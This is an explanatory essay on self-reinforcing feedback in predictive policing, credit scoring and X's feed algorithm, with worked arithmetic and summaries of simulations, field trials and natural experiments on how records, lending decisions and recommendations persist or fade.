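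### How long old records matter

Suppose A and B have equal crime, but past patrols recorded 900 incidents in A and 100 in B. The department starts patrolling evenly, and new incidents arrive in equal numbers. After 3,000 new incidents, the record contains 2,400 in A and 1,600 in B, a 60/40 split. The record lags behind the change in patrols, reaching a 51/49 split only after 39,000 new incidents since the change.

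Recovery is slower if patrols keep following the record, because new entries then partly repeat the old split. Reaching 60/40 takes about 7,000 new entries if reports have half the weight, and about two billion if they have 5 per cent. In theory the record still recovers to a single long-run outcome, but no department could distinguish such a slow recovery from path dependence within its officers' working lives.

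Discounting old events shortens the memory. PredPol's published model gives each box a constant background rate and adds a temporary increase after every crime:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e<sup>−*ω*(*t* − *t<sub>i</sub>*)</sup>

Here *μ* is the background rate, *t<sub>i</sub>* are the times of past crimes in the box, *θ* is the total number of further crimes expected to follow each crime, and *ω* sets how quickly the added risk fades. The vendor also fits the model to a limited window of past data, such as a year. Ensign and colleagues imitated this limit by giving every ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in each round.

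At that daily rate of loss, with ten new incidents a day split evenly, the 90/10 record reaches 60/40 after 138 days, compared with 300 days without discounting. Reaching 51/49 takes about a year with discounting and nearly eleven years without it.

Discounting old records also speeds up runaway feedback. Suppose a force would discover ten crimes a day if all its officers patrolled A, and eleven if they all patrolled B. If the model counts only discovered crime and its record loses 1 per cent a day, B's share of patrols rises from half to 90 per cent in about six and a half years. Without discounting, the record would have to grow 17 billion times to produce the same shift. Discounting can also shut an area out. Once A's last ball has disappeared, the department never sends an officer there, so it never adds another ball for A. This is still not irreversible in the sense used here, because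 a department that switched the model off and patrolled by some other rule would start finding crime in A again.

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn 1,000 times over 1,000 simulated days, using Oakland's past incident counts and estimates of its drug use. When the only data came from crime that patrols discovered, all the patrols ended up in the area with the most crime. That area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols when paired with the second-busiest area, and 61.0 per cent when paired with one chosen at random. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when balls were never removed from the urn, although the arithmetic above suggests a slower drift in that case.

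The researchers then replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, trained on the previous 180 days of data, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The allocations varied widely from run to run. When they filtered the input, the allocations fluctuated around the correct shares but were still very noisy.

### Simulations with city data

The best-known evidence for the loop is an earlier simulation of Oakland in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). The researchers used a national health survey to estimate where the city's drug users lived, and found them spread fairly evenly. But police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income districts than elsewhere. When they ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011, it flagged the districts already over-represented in those records. Black residents would have experienced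 targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal.

Lum and Isaac then added feedback to the simulation. They assumed that patrols would raise the number of crimes observed in each flagged square by 20 per cent, and added these extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between flagged and unflagged squares widened steadily. But ordinary records kept coming in from every square, so the extra crimes could inflate a square's count by no more than a fifth. This limited the amplification, making it milder than the runaway feedback in the urn model.

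Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was useful because the records could be compared with an independent survey, and that the feedback result did not depend on the drug-use estimates being right. The result does depend on the assumed 20 per cent. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, pointed out that the study used no PredPol predictions.

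In a simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues also compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, the older practice of mapping recent crime and patrolling where it is densest. They used two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month of crime and the other on at least a year of it. They simulated 300 days from January 2019, with 20 runs in each of eight settings. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the types of crime, and whether residents reported 40 per cent of crimes or none.

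PredPol detected the largest average share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average police presence. But its allocations became unequal faster on most measures. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in three under the long-memory map. By the last day, the long-memory map was the most accurate in six settings. This fits the urn arithmetic, in which a long record weakens the effect of both new distortions and corrections, though the methods also differ in other ways.

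PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when the data covered all crimes. Even with all crimes included, Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations. The drift sometimes slowed or reversed as the pattern of real crime changed, unlike in the urn model, where crime rates are fixed. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crime as all crime and assumed that patrols deter nobody, so their results are better evidence about how the methods differ than about what would happen in Baltimore.

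### What patrols did in the field

All the results described so far come from mathematics or simulation. The main field experiment ran from November 2011 to January 2013 in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, which has since stopped using PredPol. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol in their spare time during their shifts. Either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst drew the map. The choice was random, and the officers did not know which had drawn it. The divisions had 124, 152 and 234 usable test days.

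The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so many more crimes occurred there that arrests per crime were the same or lower. Two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol. They limited the finding to forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles based on reported crime, and thought pessimism might be warranted for forecasts based on arrests.

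The trial could not detect a long-run feedback loop. Officers followed the algorithm on some days and the analyst on others, in the same streets, so any imbalance that built up in the records would have affected both. The comparison also shows only whether the algorithm was worse than an analyst, who may have been subject to a similar loop.

Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, reanalysed the trial using arrests per 100,000 residents and concluded that the algorithm had raised Black arrest rates inside the boxes. This is weak evidence against the original finding. A group's population is the same on days with and without the algorithm, so dividing by it cannot change the proportional rise in that group's arrests. The different conclusion came from applying a statistical test designed for counts to rates, which gave small groups extra influence. Isaac also found that, in the quarter of neighbourhoods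 with the most reported crime, Black arrest rates rose by more than a third in all three divisions after PredPol arrived. A growing feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could a citywide change in policing, and the analysis included no divisions without PredPol for comparison.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured only one link of the loop, which is how the records change when software flags a box. On 20 November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used. Officers began receiving a new set of boxes, while the software kept computing the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers had received with similar boxes they would have received without the change.

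Flagging a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in a shift, or nearly 30 per cent. The reduction was 19 per cent when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so crime had apparently not just moved into neighbouring boxes. Reports of shots fired rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, and traffic incidents seemed to rise too, though the evidence was weaker. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among White people, with no comparable fall among Black people. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so these are the effects of flagging a box, not of a measured amount of patrolling.

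The direction of the loop therefore depends on which crimes go into the forecast. PredPol's inputs in this jurisdiction included shots-fired calls, which would tend to bring officers back to the same box, and burglaries, robberies and car thefts, whose decline would tend to move officers on. If all incidents counted equally, a flagged box would lose roughly 2.5 recorded incidents per 1,000, and the loop would correct itself. If a department forecast traffic offences or drug possession, the loop could easily reinforce itself instead. Departments also can't count on deterrence. R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a think tank's review, cites a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which predictive policing produced no meaningful drop in property crime.

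The field studies show that flagging a place changes its crime records and can change who gets arrested. The full loop, in which forecasts and records drive each other further from the true pattern of crime, has appeared only in simulations. To observe the loop in the field, researchers would need to follow similar districts with and without the software for years.

### When only the top boxes get a patrol

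The urn model divides patrols among areas in proportion to their recorded crime. PredPol's customers instead used a cutoff. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, the software flagged the 24 riskiest boxes in each district. A cutoff can create hysteresis even when most recorded crimes come from residents' reports.

Suppose a department can patrol only one of two boxes, and chooses the one with more recorded crime in the previous month. Each box has 10 reported crimes a month, and a patrol discovers another 20 per cent. The patrolled box then records 12 crimes and the other 10, so the patrol stays where it is. It also stays if reported crime in the second box rises to 11. If reported crime there rises to 13 for a month, the patrol moves to the second box, and it remains after reported crime falls back to 10, because that box now records 12. The patrol can therefore stay in either box indefinitely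 when each has 10 reported crimes a month. It returns to the first box only if reported crime there exceeds 12.

If the patrol instead prevents 30 per cent of crime and discovers no extra crimes, the patrolled box records 7 crimes and the other records 10. The patrol then switches boxes every month, so neither allocation becomes permanent.

Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Chapman and colleagues (2022) in which crimes occurred at random across a map and police patrolled the ten top-ranked regions. Clear hot spots appeared within 48 days, but not when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the limit of ten regions, rather than the forecasting model, may have caused the hot spots.

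In Jabri's data, 1,924 boxes made the original list for at least one day shift over about nine months. Nearly half made it for fewer than six shifts and 94 per cent for 100 or fewer, so most were not locked in. The other 120 or so made it on more than 100 of the 287 days. Crime may be persistently high in these boxes, or patrols may have kept them on the list. A department could find out by withholding patrols from a random selection of them and checking whether those boxes drop off the list sooner than the rest.

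## Does a low credit score keep itself low?

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and missed payments, and lenders use scores based on those records to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. These decisions affect later records. A lender that refuses someone never learns whether that person would have repaid. Someone refused by banks may take an expensive loan instead, and other lenders may treat that loan as a sign of trouble.

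A loan that no one makes produces no repayment data, whereas residents' reports give the police some information about places that officers do not visit.

### A belief that nothing corrects

Suppose a lender earns 10 on every repaid loan and loses 50 on every default. If a share *p* of borrowers repay, the average profit per loan is

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 60*p* − 50

so lending pays only if more than 83.3 per cent repay. One group of applicants would in fact repay 90 per cent of the time, which would earn the lender 4 per loan. But the lender starts with a more pessimistic belief, as if it had already seen eight repayments and two defaults. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(8, 2), a distribution over possible repayment rates with a mean of 80 per cent. At that rate the lender expects to lose 2 per loan, so it refuses the whole group.

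Because of selective labels, the estimate will still be 80 per cent in ten years, however often the lender retrains its model. Similarly, an area in the urn model gets no more patrols once its last ball is gone.

Now suppose the lender makes 20 trial loans and 18 borrowers repay, earning the lender 80 in total. Adding these results to the earlier counts gives Beta(26, 4), with a mean of 86.7 per cent. The lender now expects to earn 2 per loan and keeps lending without help. Before the trial, it expected to lose 2 on each of the 20 loans, so a government that wanted the trial to happen would have had to guarantee 40.

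The trial might have gone differently:

| Loans repaid, out of 20 | New estimate | Expected profit per later loan | Chance if the true rate is 90% | Chance by the lender's first belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93.3% | 6 | 12% | 9% |
| 19 | 90.0% | 4 | 27% | 13% |
| 18 | 86.7% | 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 17 | 83.3% | 0 | 19% | 14% |
| 16 or fewer | 80.0% or less | none, lending stops | 13% | 50% |

Even if the true rate is 90 per cent, there is about a one-in-three chance that the trial gives the lender no reason to continue. If the lender stops, the unlucky estimate stays in place, which is an example of path dependence. A bigger trial makes this less likely. With 100 loans, the chance of ending above the break-even rate is about 98 per cent.

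A lender that overestimates how likely a group is to repay makes loans, loses money and lowers its estimate. Over time, the mistakes that remain will therefore tend to be the pessimistic ones.

A change in the terms of lending could also end the exclusion. If the loss on a default fell below 40, the break-even rate would drop below 80 per cent and the lender would start lending. Once it had learned the true rate, it would keep lending after the loss returned to 50, and would stop only if the loss rose above 90. This resembles hysteresis but happens only once, because a lender that remembers the true rate will from then on start and stop lending at the same loss, 90.

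### Why a bank might not run the trial

A lender that considered profits from future loans might pay for the trial itself. It initially believes there is a 36 per cent chance that at least 18 borrowers will repay. Weighted by the lender's probabilities, the profits in the table make the trial worth about 1.35 for each loan it could make afterwards. Ignoring interest, a lender that expects to make 30 or more later loans to the group should therefore be willing to spend 40 on the trial. The trap can last only if something keeps lenders from acting on those future profits.

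Staff incentives are one possibility. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British high-cost lender and found evidence of bias against immigrant and older applicants. It explains the bias with a model in which the firm rewards loan examiners for a short-term result instead of long-run profit, so they reject some applicants who are short of cash but would eventually be profitable.

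Limits on risk are another cause. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models two banks, a mainstream one and a subprime one that charges more. Applicants come from a majority group W and a minority group B, and loans to both groups have the same positive average return. Each bank has a value-at-risk limit, which means it must keep the probability of a large loss in any period below a fixed level, usually 1 or 5 per cent. In the model, this limit takes priority over profit.

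The banks know the average returns and how widely returns on group W vary, but the mainstream bank overestimates the variation in group B. If returns follow a normal distribution and the limit is 5 per cent, this bank lends to both groups only when

*σ̂*<sub>B</sub> ≤ (*μ*<sub>W</sub> + *μ*<sub>B</sub> + *R*)/1.645 − *σ*<sub>W</sub>

Here *μ* is a group's average return, *σ* its standard deviation, *σ̂*<sub>B</sub> the bank's estimate for group B, and *R* the largest acceptable loss. If average returns are 1, the standard deviation for group W is 1, and *R* = 2, the mainstream bank will lend to group B as long as *σ̂*<sub>B</sub> is at most 1.43. For a subprime bank that charges 50 per cent more, the limit is 2.04. If the true standard deviation for group B is 1.2 but both banks believe it is 2, only the subprime bank lends to group B.

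The model also assumes that only the bank that makes a loan sees whether the borrower repays. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that there is then an equilibrium in which the mainstream bank never lends to group B, leaving the group permanently reliant on subprime loans. They also prove that a temporary subsidy ends the trap. With the numbers above, the mainstream bank needs a payment of 0.93 in the first period to stay within its risk limit. It then lends, observes repayments and revises its estimate. Once the estimate stays below 1.43, the bank no longer needs the subsidy, and competition removes the subprime bank's extra charge.

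The subsidy is finite only because group B is safe enough to lend to without it. If the group's true standard deviation were 1.6, the bank would need support for as long as it lent. The speed of learning is also optimistic, because the bank gives its old estimate no more weight than one new loan. A bank with more confidence in its estimate would take longer to change it.

Some details of the model make the trap look more robust than it probably is. The formula adds the two standard deviations, which is right only if returns on the two groups rise and fall together. If they vary independently, the mainstream bank's cutoff in the example rises from 1.43 to about 2.2, and the bank lends to group B from the start. Each bank in the model also has to accept or refuse a whole group, but a real bank could make a few small loans without getting near its risk limit. Real lenders often share repayment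 records through credit bureaus, so a mainstream bank could also learn something from its subprime rival's loans.

### Checking for unfairness with missing outcomes

A lender checking whether it refuses people unfairly lacks the same data. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval regardless of group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a check covering only approved applicants will always find a gap of zero between groups' approval rates, because they were all approved.

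The lender can use a second model to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, but that model's errors matter more in a group with more refusals. Suppose 90 per cent of each group would repay, and the lender refuses 10 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other. If the second model underestimates repayment among refused applicants by 10 percentage points, the lender's overall estimate is 1 point too low for the first group and 6 points too low for the second, which creates a false 5-point gap between them.

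Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit both the measured gap and the likely error from guessing. Their method also rewards the lender for approving some applicants it is unsure about. In simulations based partly on real data, the method came close to the fairness and performance of a lender that could see every outcome.

Refusals can also change who applies. In the lending simulator from *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), groups that a lender keeps refusing gradually stop applying. A guarantee for the lender may then come too late, because correcting the lender's belief does not help people who no longer apply.

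When the simulated lender aimed for equality of opportunity, between 15 and 26 per cent of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed to equalise the groups' wealth, it lent to nearly everyone. One version of this policy closed the wealth gap and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. However, the simulation understates the harm these policies could do, because borrowers who default end up no poorer than before.

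In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), repaying raises an applicant's score and defaulting lowers it. The paper analyzes when a fairer policy is also better for the lender once the population has responded. If fairness means helping the worst-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate, the fairer policy is better for the lender when lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would.

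In the earlier example, a borrower at the break-even point repays five times out of six. As a rough guide, lending to such people raises their average score if a default lowers a score by less than five times the amount a repayment raises it. If defaults lower scores by more than that, approving more people can lower the scores of the group it was supposed to help. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender that judges itself by accuracy can appear to improve because its applicants have become worse off, since clear-cut bad risks are easier to classify.

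### When a loan lowers the score

Credit bureaus give lenders some of the information they would otherwise lack in the subprime trap, but a record of borrowing from an expensive lender can itself count against the borrower.

Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2020), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, found that taking a loan from a high-cost UK lender reduced applicants' credit scores and the amount that banks later lent them, but had no effect on whether they repaid their debts. The researchers call this a self-reinforcing stigma. A person with less bank credit has more reason to return to the expensive lender, and another loan there may keep the score down.

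This is a loop in beliefs because the published paper reports that the expensive loan had no effect on defaults for the average applicant. If the loan had made people more likely to default, the lower score would have been an accurate forecast. *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2016), an early draft of the paper, did report more defaults.

Other British evidence points towards real financial harm. In *How do payday loans affect borrowers?*, Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2019) matched 99 per cent of the payday loans approved in the UK over two years to borrowers' credit files. They compared applicants just above and below the score cutoffs lenders used for approval. The loans gave brief relief, then persistent increases in defaults and in breaches of overdraft limits. Because this study covers almost the whole market rather than one lender, the unchanged repayment rate in the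 other study may not be typical of expensive credit. A low score can still sustain itself if borrowers default more, but borrowers would need cheaper loans or less debt to break that loop, and correcting lenders' beliefs would not be enough.

Liberman and colleagues found no effect on people whom lenders already regarded as high-risk when they applied. This suggests that the stigma is limited, because lenders who already expect the worst learn little from another expensive loan.

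### Does erasing the record undo the effect?

If a record keeps a score low, deleting the record should raise the score, and the improvement should last. Many countries require credit bureaus to delete bad marks after a number of years, so researchers can test this prediction.

In the United States, credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's record after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed tens of thousands of former bankrupts. When the bankruptcy was removed, the scores of those who already had fairly good credit overtook those of another 19 per cent of the population, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. But the improvement was gone within a year. By 18 months, scores were lower than the scores before removal would have predicted, and people whose bankruptcies had been removed later had more debt and late payments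 than expected. In Musto's view, the removal had led lenders to give these people too much credit.

The reversal is less certain than the initial jump. Musto's month-by-month figures come from 96 people whose bankruptcy record was removed, although a larger sample of 2,888 also showed a reversal. Both analyses compared former bankrupts with people who had similar starting scores but no bankruptcy on file, and the former bankrupts' scores might have fallen behind anyway.

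Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019) made a closer comparison in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*. American credit bureaus remove Chapter 13 bankruptcies after seven years and Chapter 7 bankruptcies after ten, so the researchers could compare people whose bankruptcy record disappeared at seven years with people who still had theirs. Removal immediately raised scores by 9 points, from an average of 594. The gain then shrank but did not reverse within three years. Credit card limits grew over the same period, and by the end were $1,328 higher than they would otherwise have been, an increase of nearly half.

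An earlier study of a different bureau's data, *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017), found that credit scores rose 14 points after a bankruptcy record disappeared, and that the gain showed no sign of fading over three years. That estimate relies more on comparing the same people before and after, so it may include some of the ordinary recovery that follows a bankruptcy. Neither study supports Musto's reversal, though their results differ on how well the gain lasts.

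The deleted bankruptcies did help predict missed payments. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared people with a recently removed bankruptcy with others who had the same earlier score and no bankruptcy. The former bankrupts were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than the others, whose rate was 19.3 per cent. Lenders' caution was therefore not purely self-fulfilling. In the job market, however, a hidden bankruptcy barely predicted whether someone would stay employed, and removing the record had very little effect on employment or earnings.

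Swedish borrowers kept their gains for longer. Until October 2003, the main Swedish credit bureau deleted records of missed payments at the end of the year in which they became three years old. It then began to delete them after exactly three years, which cut the average time on file from three and a half years to three. Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, found that people's scores stayed significantly better for two and a half years after the records were deleted. These borrowers applied for nearly twice as many loans and had nearly twice as much credit as before.

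Swedish arrears include unpaid parking tickets and forgotten bills, so they may reveal less about a person's finances than an American bankruptcy does. People with a clean file also have more to lose from another missed payment. There is some evidence against this second explanation, since borrowers whose arrears disappeared sooner under the new rule went on to default more often. Banks also tightened their standards for people with any given score when the bureau announced the change. Overall, Swedish households still got more credit, and total defaults did not rise.

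The benefit of a deletion depends heavily on what else is in the file. Swedes' estimated probability of default fell by 14 percentage points on average when they lost their last remaining arrear, but by only 2 when they lost some arrears and kept others. Musto likewise found no clear benefit for former bankrupts in the bottom tenth of scores. A person with several bad marks may therefore see little improvement for years as the marks expire one by one, then a large improvement when the last one expires.

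### Who pays for a deletion

Chile made a much larger deletion in February 2012, when a new law required credit bureaus to stop reporting existing defaults for everyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total. The law covered 2.8 million people, or 21 per cent of adults. Lenders could no longer use bureau records to tell these people apart from those who had never defaulted.

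In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) trained models with and without the deleted records to see how losing the records would change lenders' forecasts. Some people looked safer, and their borrowing rose by about 12 per cent. But 61 per cent of people looked riskier, because lenders could no longer see that they had a cleaner history than others like them. This group's borrowing fell by 6.4 per cent. Borrowing across both groups fell by 3.5 per cent, or about $40 million over six months. The median interest rate on small loans rose from 26 per cent to more than 31 per cent.

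The people who lost most tended to be poorer borrowers who had no defaults but otherwise closely resembled those the law was meant to help. So deleting one person's bad record can worsen credit for a similar person who never defaulted.

Within three years, the number of Chileans with a reported default had nearly returned to its old level and was still rising. Many people whose records had been removed had defaulted again. The law removed records once but did not change incomes, loan terms or the rules for recording new defaults. If old records had been the main obstacle for these people, the number should have stayed lower for longer. This was the second such law in ten years, after one passed in 2002.

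Deleting a record that lenders learn little from has much less effect in either direction. In April 2023, American credit bureaus removed medical debts of less than $500. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* (Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compared people whose debts had been just below that limit with people just above it. The number of medical debts on file fell by 61 per cent, but the researchers found no benefit to credit scores, card limits or repayment over the next two years. They could rule out an average rise in credit scores of more than about 5.5 points. Leaving medical debts out of their own scoring models made almost no difference to how well the models predicted default.

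The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had expected a larger rise in scores. Its *Consumer Credit and the Removal of Medical Collections from Credit Reports* looked at medical debts that disappeared from files between 2012 and 2020, and found that scores rose by an average of 25 points soon afterwards. The comparison by Duarte and colleagues is more convincing for the 2023 deletion, because people with a $490 bill are much like people with a $510 bill, whereas someone whose medical debt disappeared at another time might have been recovering financially anyway. Scoring formulas had also changed by 2023, and some gave medical debts less weight or none.

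### Missed payments early in life

The loops described so far start with a low score or a pessimistic lender. Scores may instead be low, and stay low, mainly because people keep having trouble repaying.

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. In 2020, the average score was 719 for White Americans and 621 for Black Americans. The gap was 97 points at age 30 and 92 points at age 60. If a feedback loop kept pushing low scores lower, the gap would tend to widen with age.

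Serious late payments appear early. By age 25, 69 per cent of Black Americans and 31 per cent of White Americans had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report. The figure was 60 per cent for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth and 15 per cent for those whose parents were in the richest fifth. Most of these payments were for credit cards, student loans and household or medical bills, which have fairly standard terms, so the researchers doubt that worse loan terms explain the gaps. Differences in income, measured over more than a decade, accounted for only 30 per cent of the racial gap in repayment.

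Repayment varied a great deal with where people grew up. To separate the effect of a place from the kind of families who live there, Bakker and colleagues studied families that moved between counties when their children were at different ages. The longer children lived in a county where other people repaid their debts, the more likely they were to repay their own as adults, even at the same income. The researchers conclude that most of the difference in repayment between home towns is a causal effect of growing up there. Correcting a lender's belief about a 40-year-old or deleting that person's record would not undo that effect.

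Two tests of whether the scores are biased give conflicting results on the same data. Among people with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black borrowers and 47 per cent of White borrowers became seriously late on a debt within four years. By that test, scores understate the difference in risk between the groups. But among people who did not become seriously late, Black borrowers' scores had been on average 71 points lower than White borrowers'. Both results can hold because the groups have different overall rates of late payment, and when those rates differ, only a score that predicts perfectly can pass both tests.

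Bakker and colleagues' evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that lenders' mistaken beliefs cause most of the gap. Most American adults have some kind of credit file, so selective labels are a smaller problem for a national score than for one lender that refuses a whole group. Some self-reinforcement is still possible. Among people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, Black borrowers' scores were about 13 points lower in 2012. Their files must differ in other ways, such as how old their accounts are or how much of their credit limit they use, and both depend partly on past lending decisions.

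Low credit scores could also perpetuate themselves across generations. Children of parents with the lowest scores were about 44 percentage points more likely to fall behind on debts than children of parents with the highest, even after the researchers controlled for both generations' income and wealth. Part of this gap may come from habits that parents pass on, and part from the strain of growing up in a household that could not borrow cheaply. If that strain contributes, a parent's low score helps to produce the child's. The deletion studies follow adults for about three years at most, so they could not detect an effect that takes a generation to appear.

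## Do the effects of a recommendation algorithm fade when it is switched off?

A recommendation algorithm ranks posts, songs or videos by how likely a person is to respond to them, and learns from the responses. Its users may form habits, change their opinions or follow new accounts, and these changes could last after the algorithm is switched off. People can switch off a feed algorithm with one tap, so researchers can pay a randomly chosen group to do it. Such experiments are rarely possible with credit scores.

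### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The default, algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and was run without the company's help. The researchers paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

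Before the experiment, 3,759 participants (76 per cent) used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 (24 per cent) used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who switched to the other feed with those who kept their original one.

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent interval for the Zelensky estimate runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points. Switching the algorithm off changed the same three measures by one point or less, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

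| Feed before and during the experiment | Prioritises Republican issues | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Follows a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

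On the three opinion measures, people who switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along, and people who switched it off remained close to them too. Only those who kept the chronological feed throughout differed from the other groups. An algorithm whose effects on opinions persist after it is switched off would produce this pattern.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The changes in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

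### What stays in the feed

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6 per cent of the chronological ones. The algorithmic feeds also had more posts from political activists (27.3 per cent against 21.5 per cent) and fewer from news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7 per cent).

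People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed. The list of followed accounts is accumulated state that determines what appears in the chronological feed, so the algorithm can alter that feed too. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not, a relative increase of 60 per cent.

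This mechanism is plausible, but it probably accounts for only part of the change in opinion. The proportion of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points. Even if all of those people had turned against Zelensky, that would explain only half of the 7.4-point shift. People who already followed such accounts may have added more of them, and the posts that the algorithm inserted may have persuaded some people directly. The data on follows are also limited, since only 556 of the participants who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team did not expect such one-directional effects. Replication is especially important because the result was unexpected.

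### Two groups with different histories

No participant in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The estimates for switching it on and switching it off come from different groups of people, who had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed had made a deliberate choice, were slightly older and more educated, and used X more often and more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a change. In that case, switching the algorithm off might have had little effect because it had never influenced its regular users much.

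Weak statistical power is a less convincing explanation for the small effect of switching off, because the switch-off group was three times as large as the switch-on group. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, calculated from the published P-value. A complete reversal would have been −0.12, and even a quarter of that reversal falls just outside the interval. The two effects would add up to zero if switching off exactly undid switching on, but they add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05.

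The participants' likely earlier use of the algorithm also counts against permanent effects. Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016 and made it the default, so many of the people on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used the algorithmic one before. If its effects never faded, these people would still have shown them when the experiment began, and switching the algorithm back on should have changed little. Their opinions moved anyway, perhaps because the earlier effects had worn off. But the algorithm may also have changed in the meantime, or new subjects, such as the Trump investigations, may have given it new opinions to influence.

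### Slow fading or no fading

Seven weeks is too short to distinguish a long lag from hysteresis. Suppose the algorithm had also shifted its regular users by 0.12 standard deviations, and suppose that this effect halves every *h* weeks once they switch it off. The expected change after seven weeks is then

−0.12 × (1 − 2<sup>−7/*h*</sup>)

If the effect halves every 4 weeks, the index should fall by 0.08, which the data rule out. If it halves every 20 weeks, the index should fall by less than 0.03, which could easily have gone undetected in the experiment. An effect with a 20-week half-life would be almost gone after two years, so it would be a lag. But if the true effect of switching the algorithm on is at the bottom of its interval, even a half-life of about a month would fit the data.

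To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to start with people who have never used the algorithmic feed, such as new users. They would randomly assign one group to stay on the chronological feed, a second to use the algorithm throughout, and a third to use it for seven weeks and then return to the chronological feed. They would survey everyone every few months for at least two years. If the third group's opinions returned to those of the first, the effect would be a lag. If the gap levelled off instead, something would be sustaining it. For a fourth group, the researchers would switch the algorithm off and also restore the original list of followed accounts, to test whether the list was responsible.

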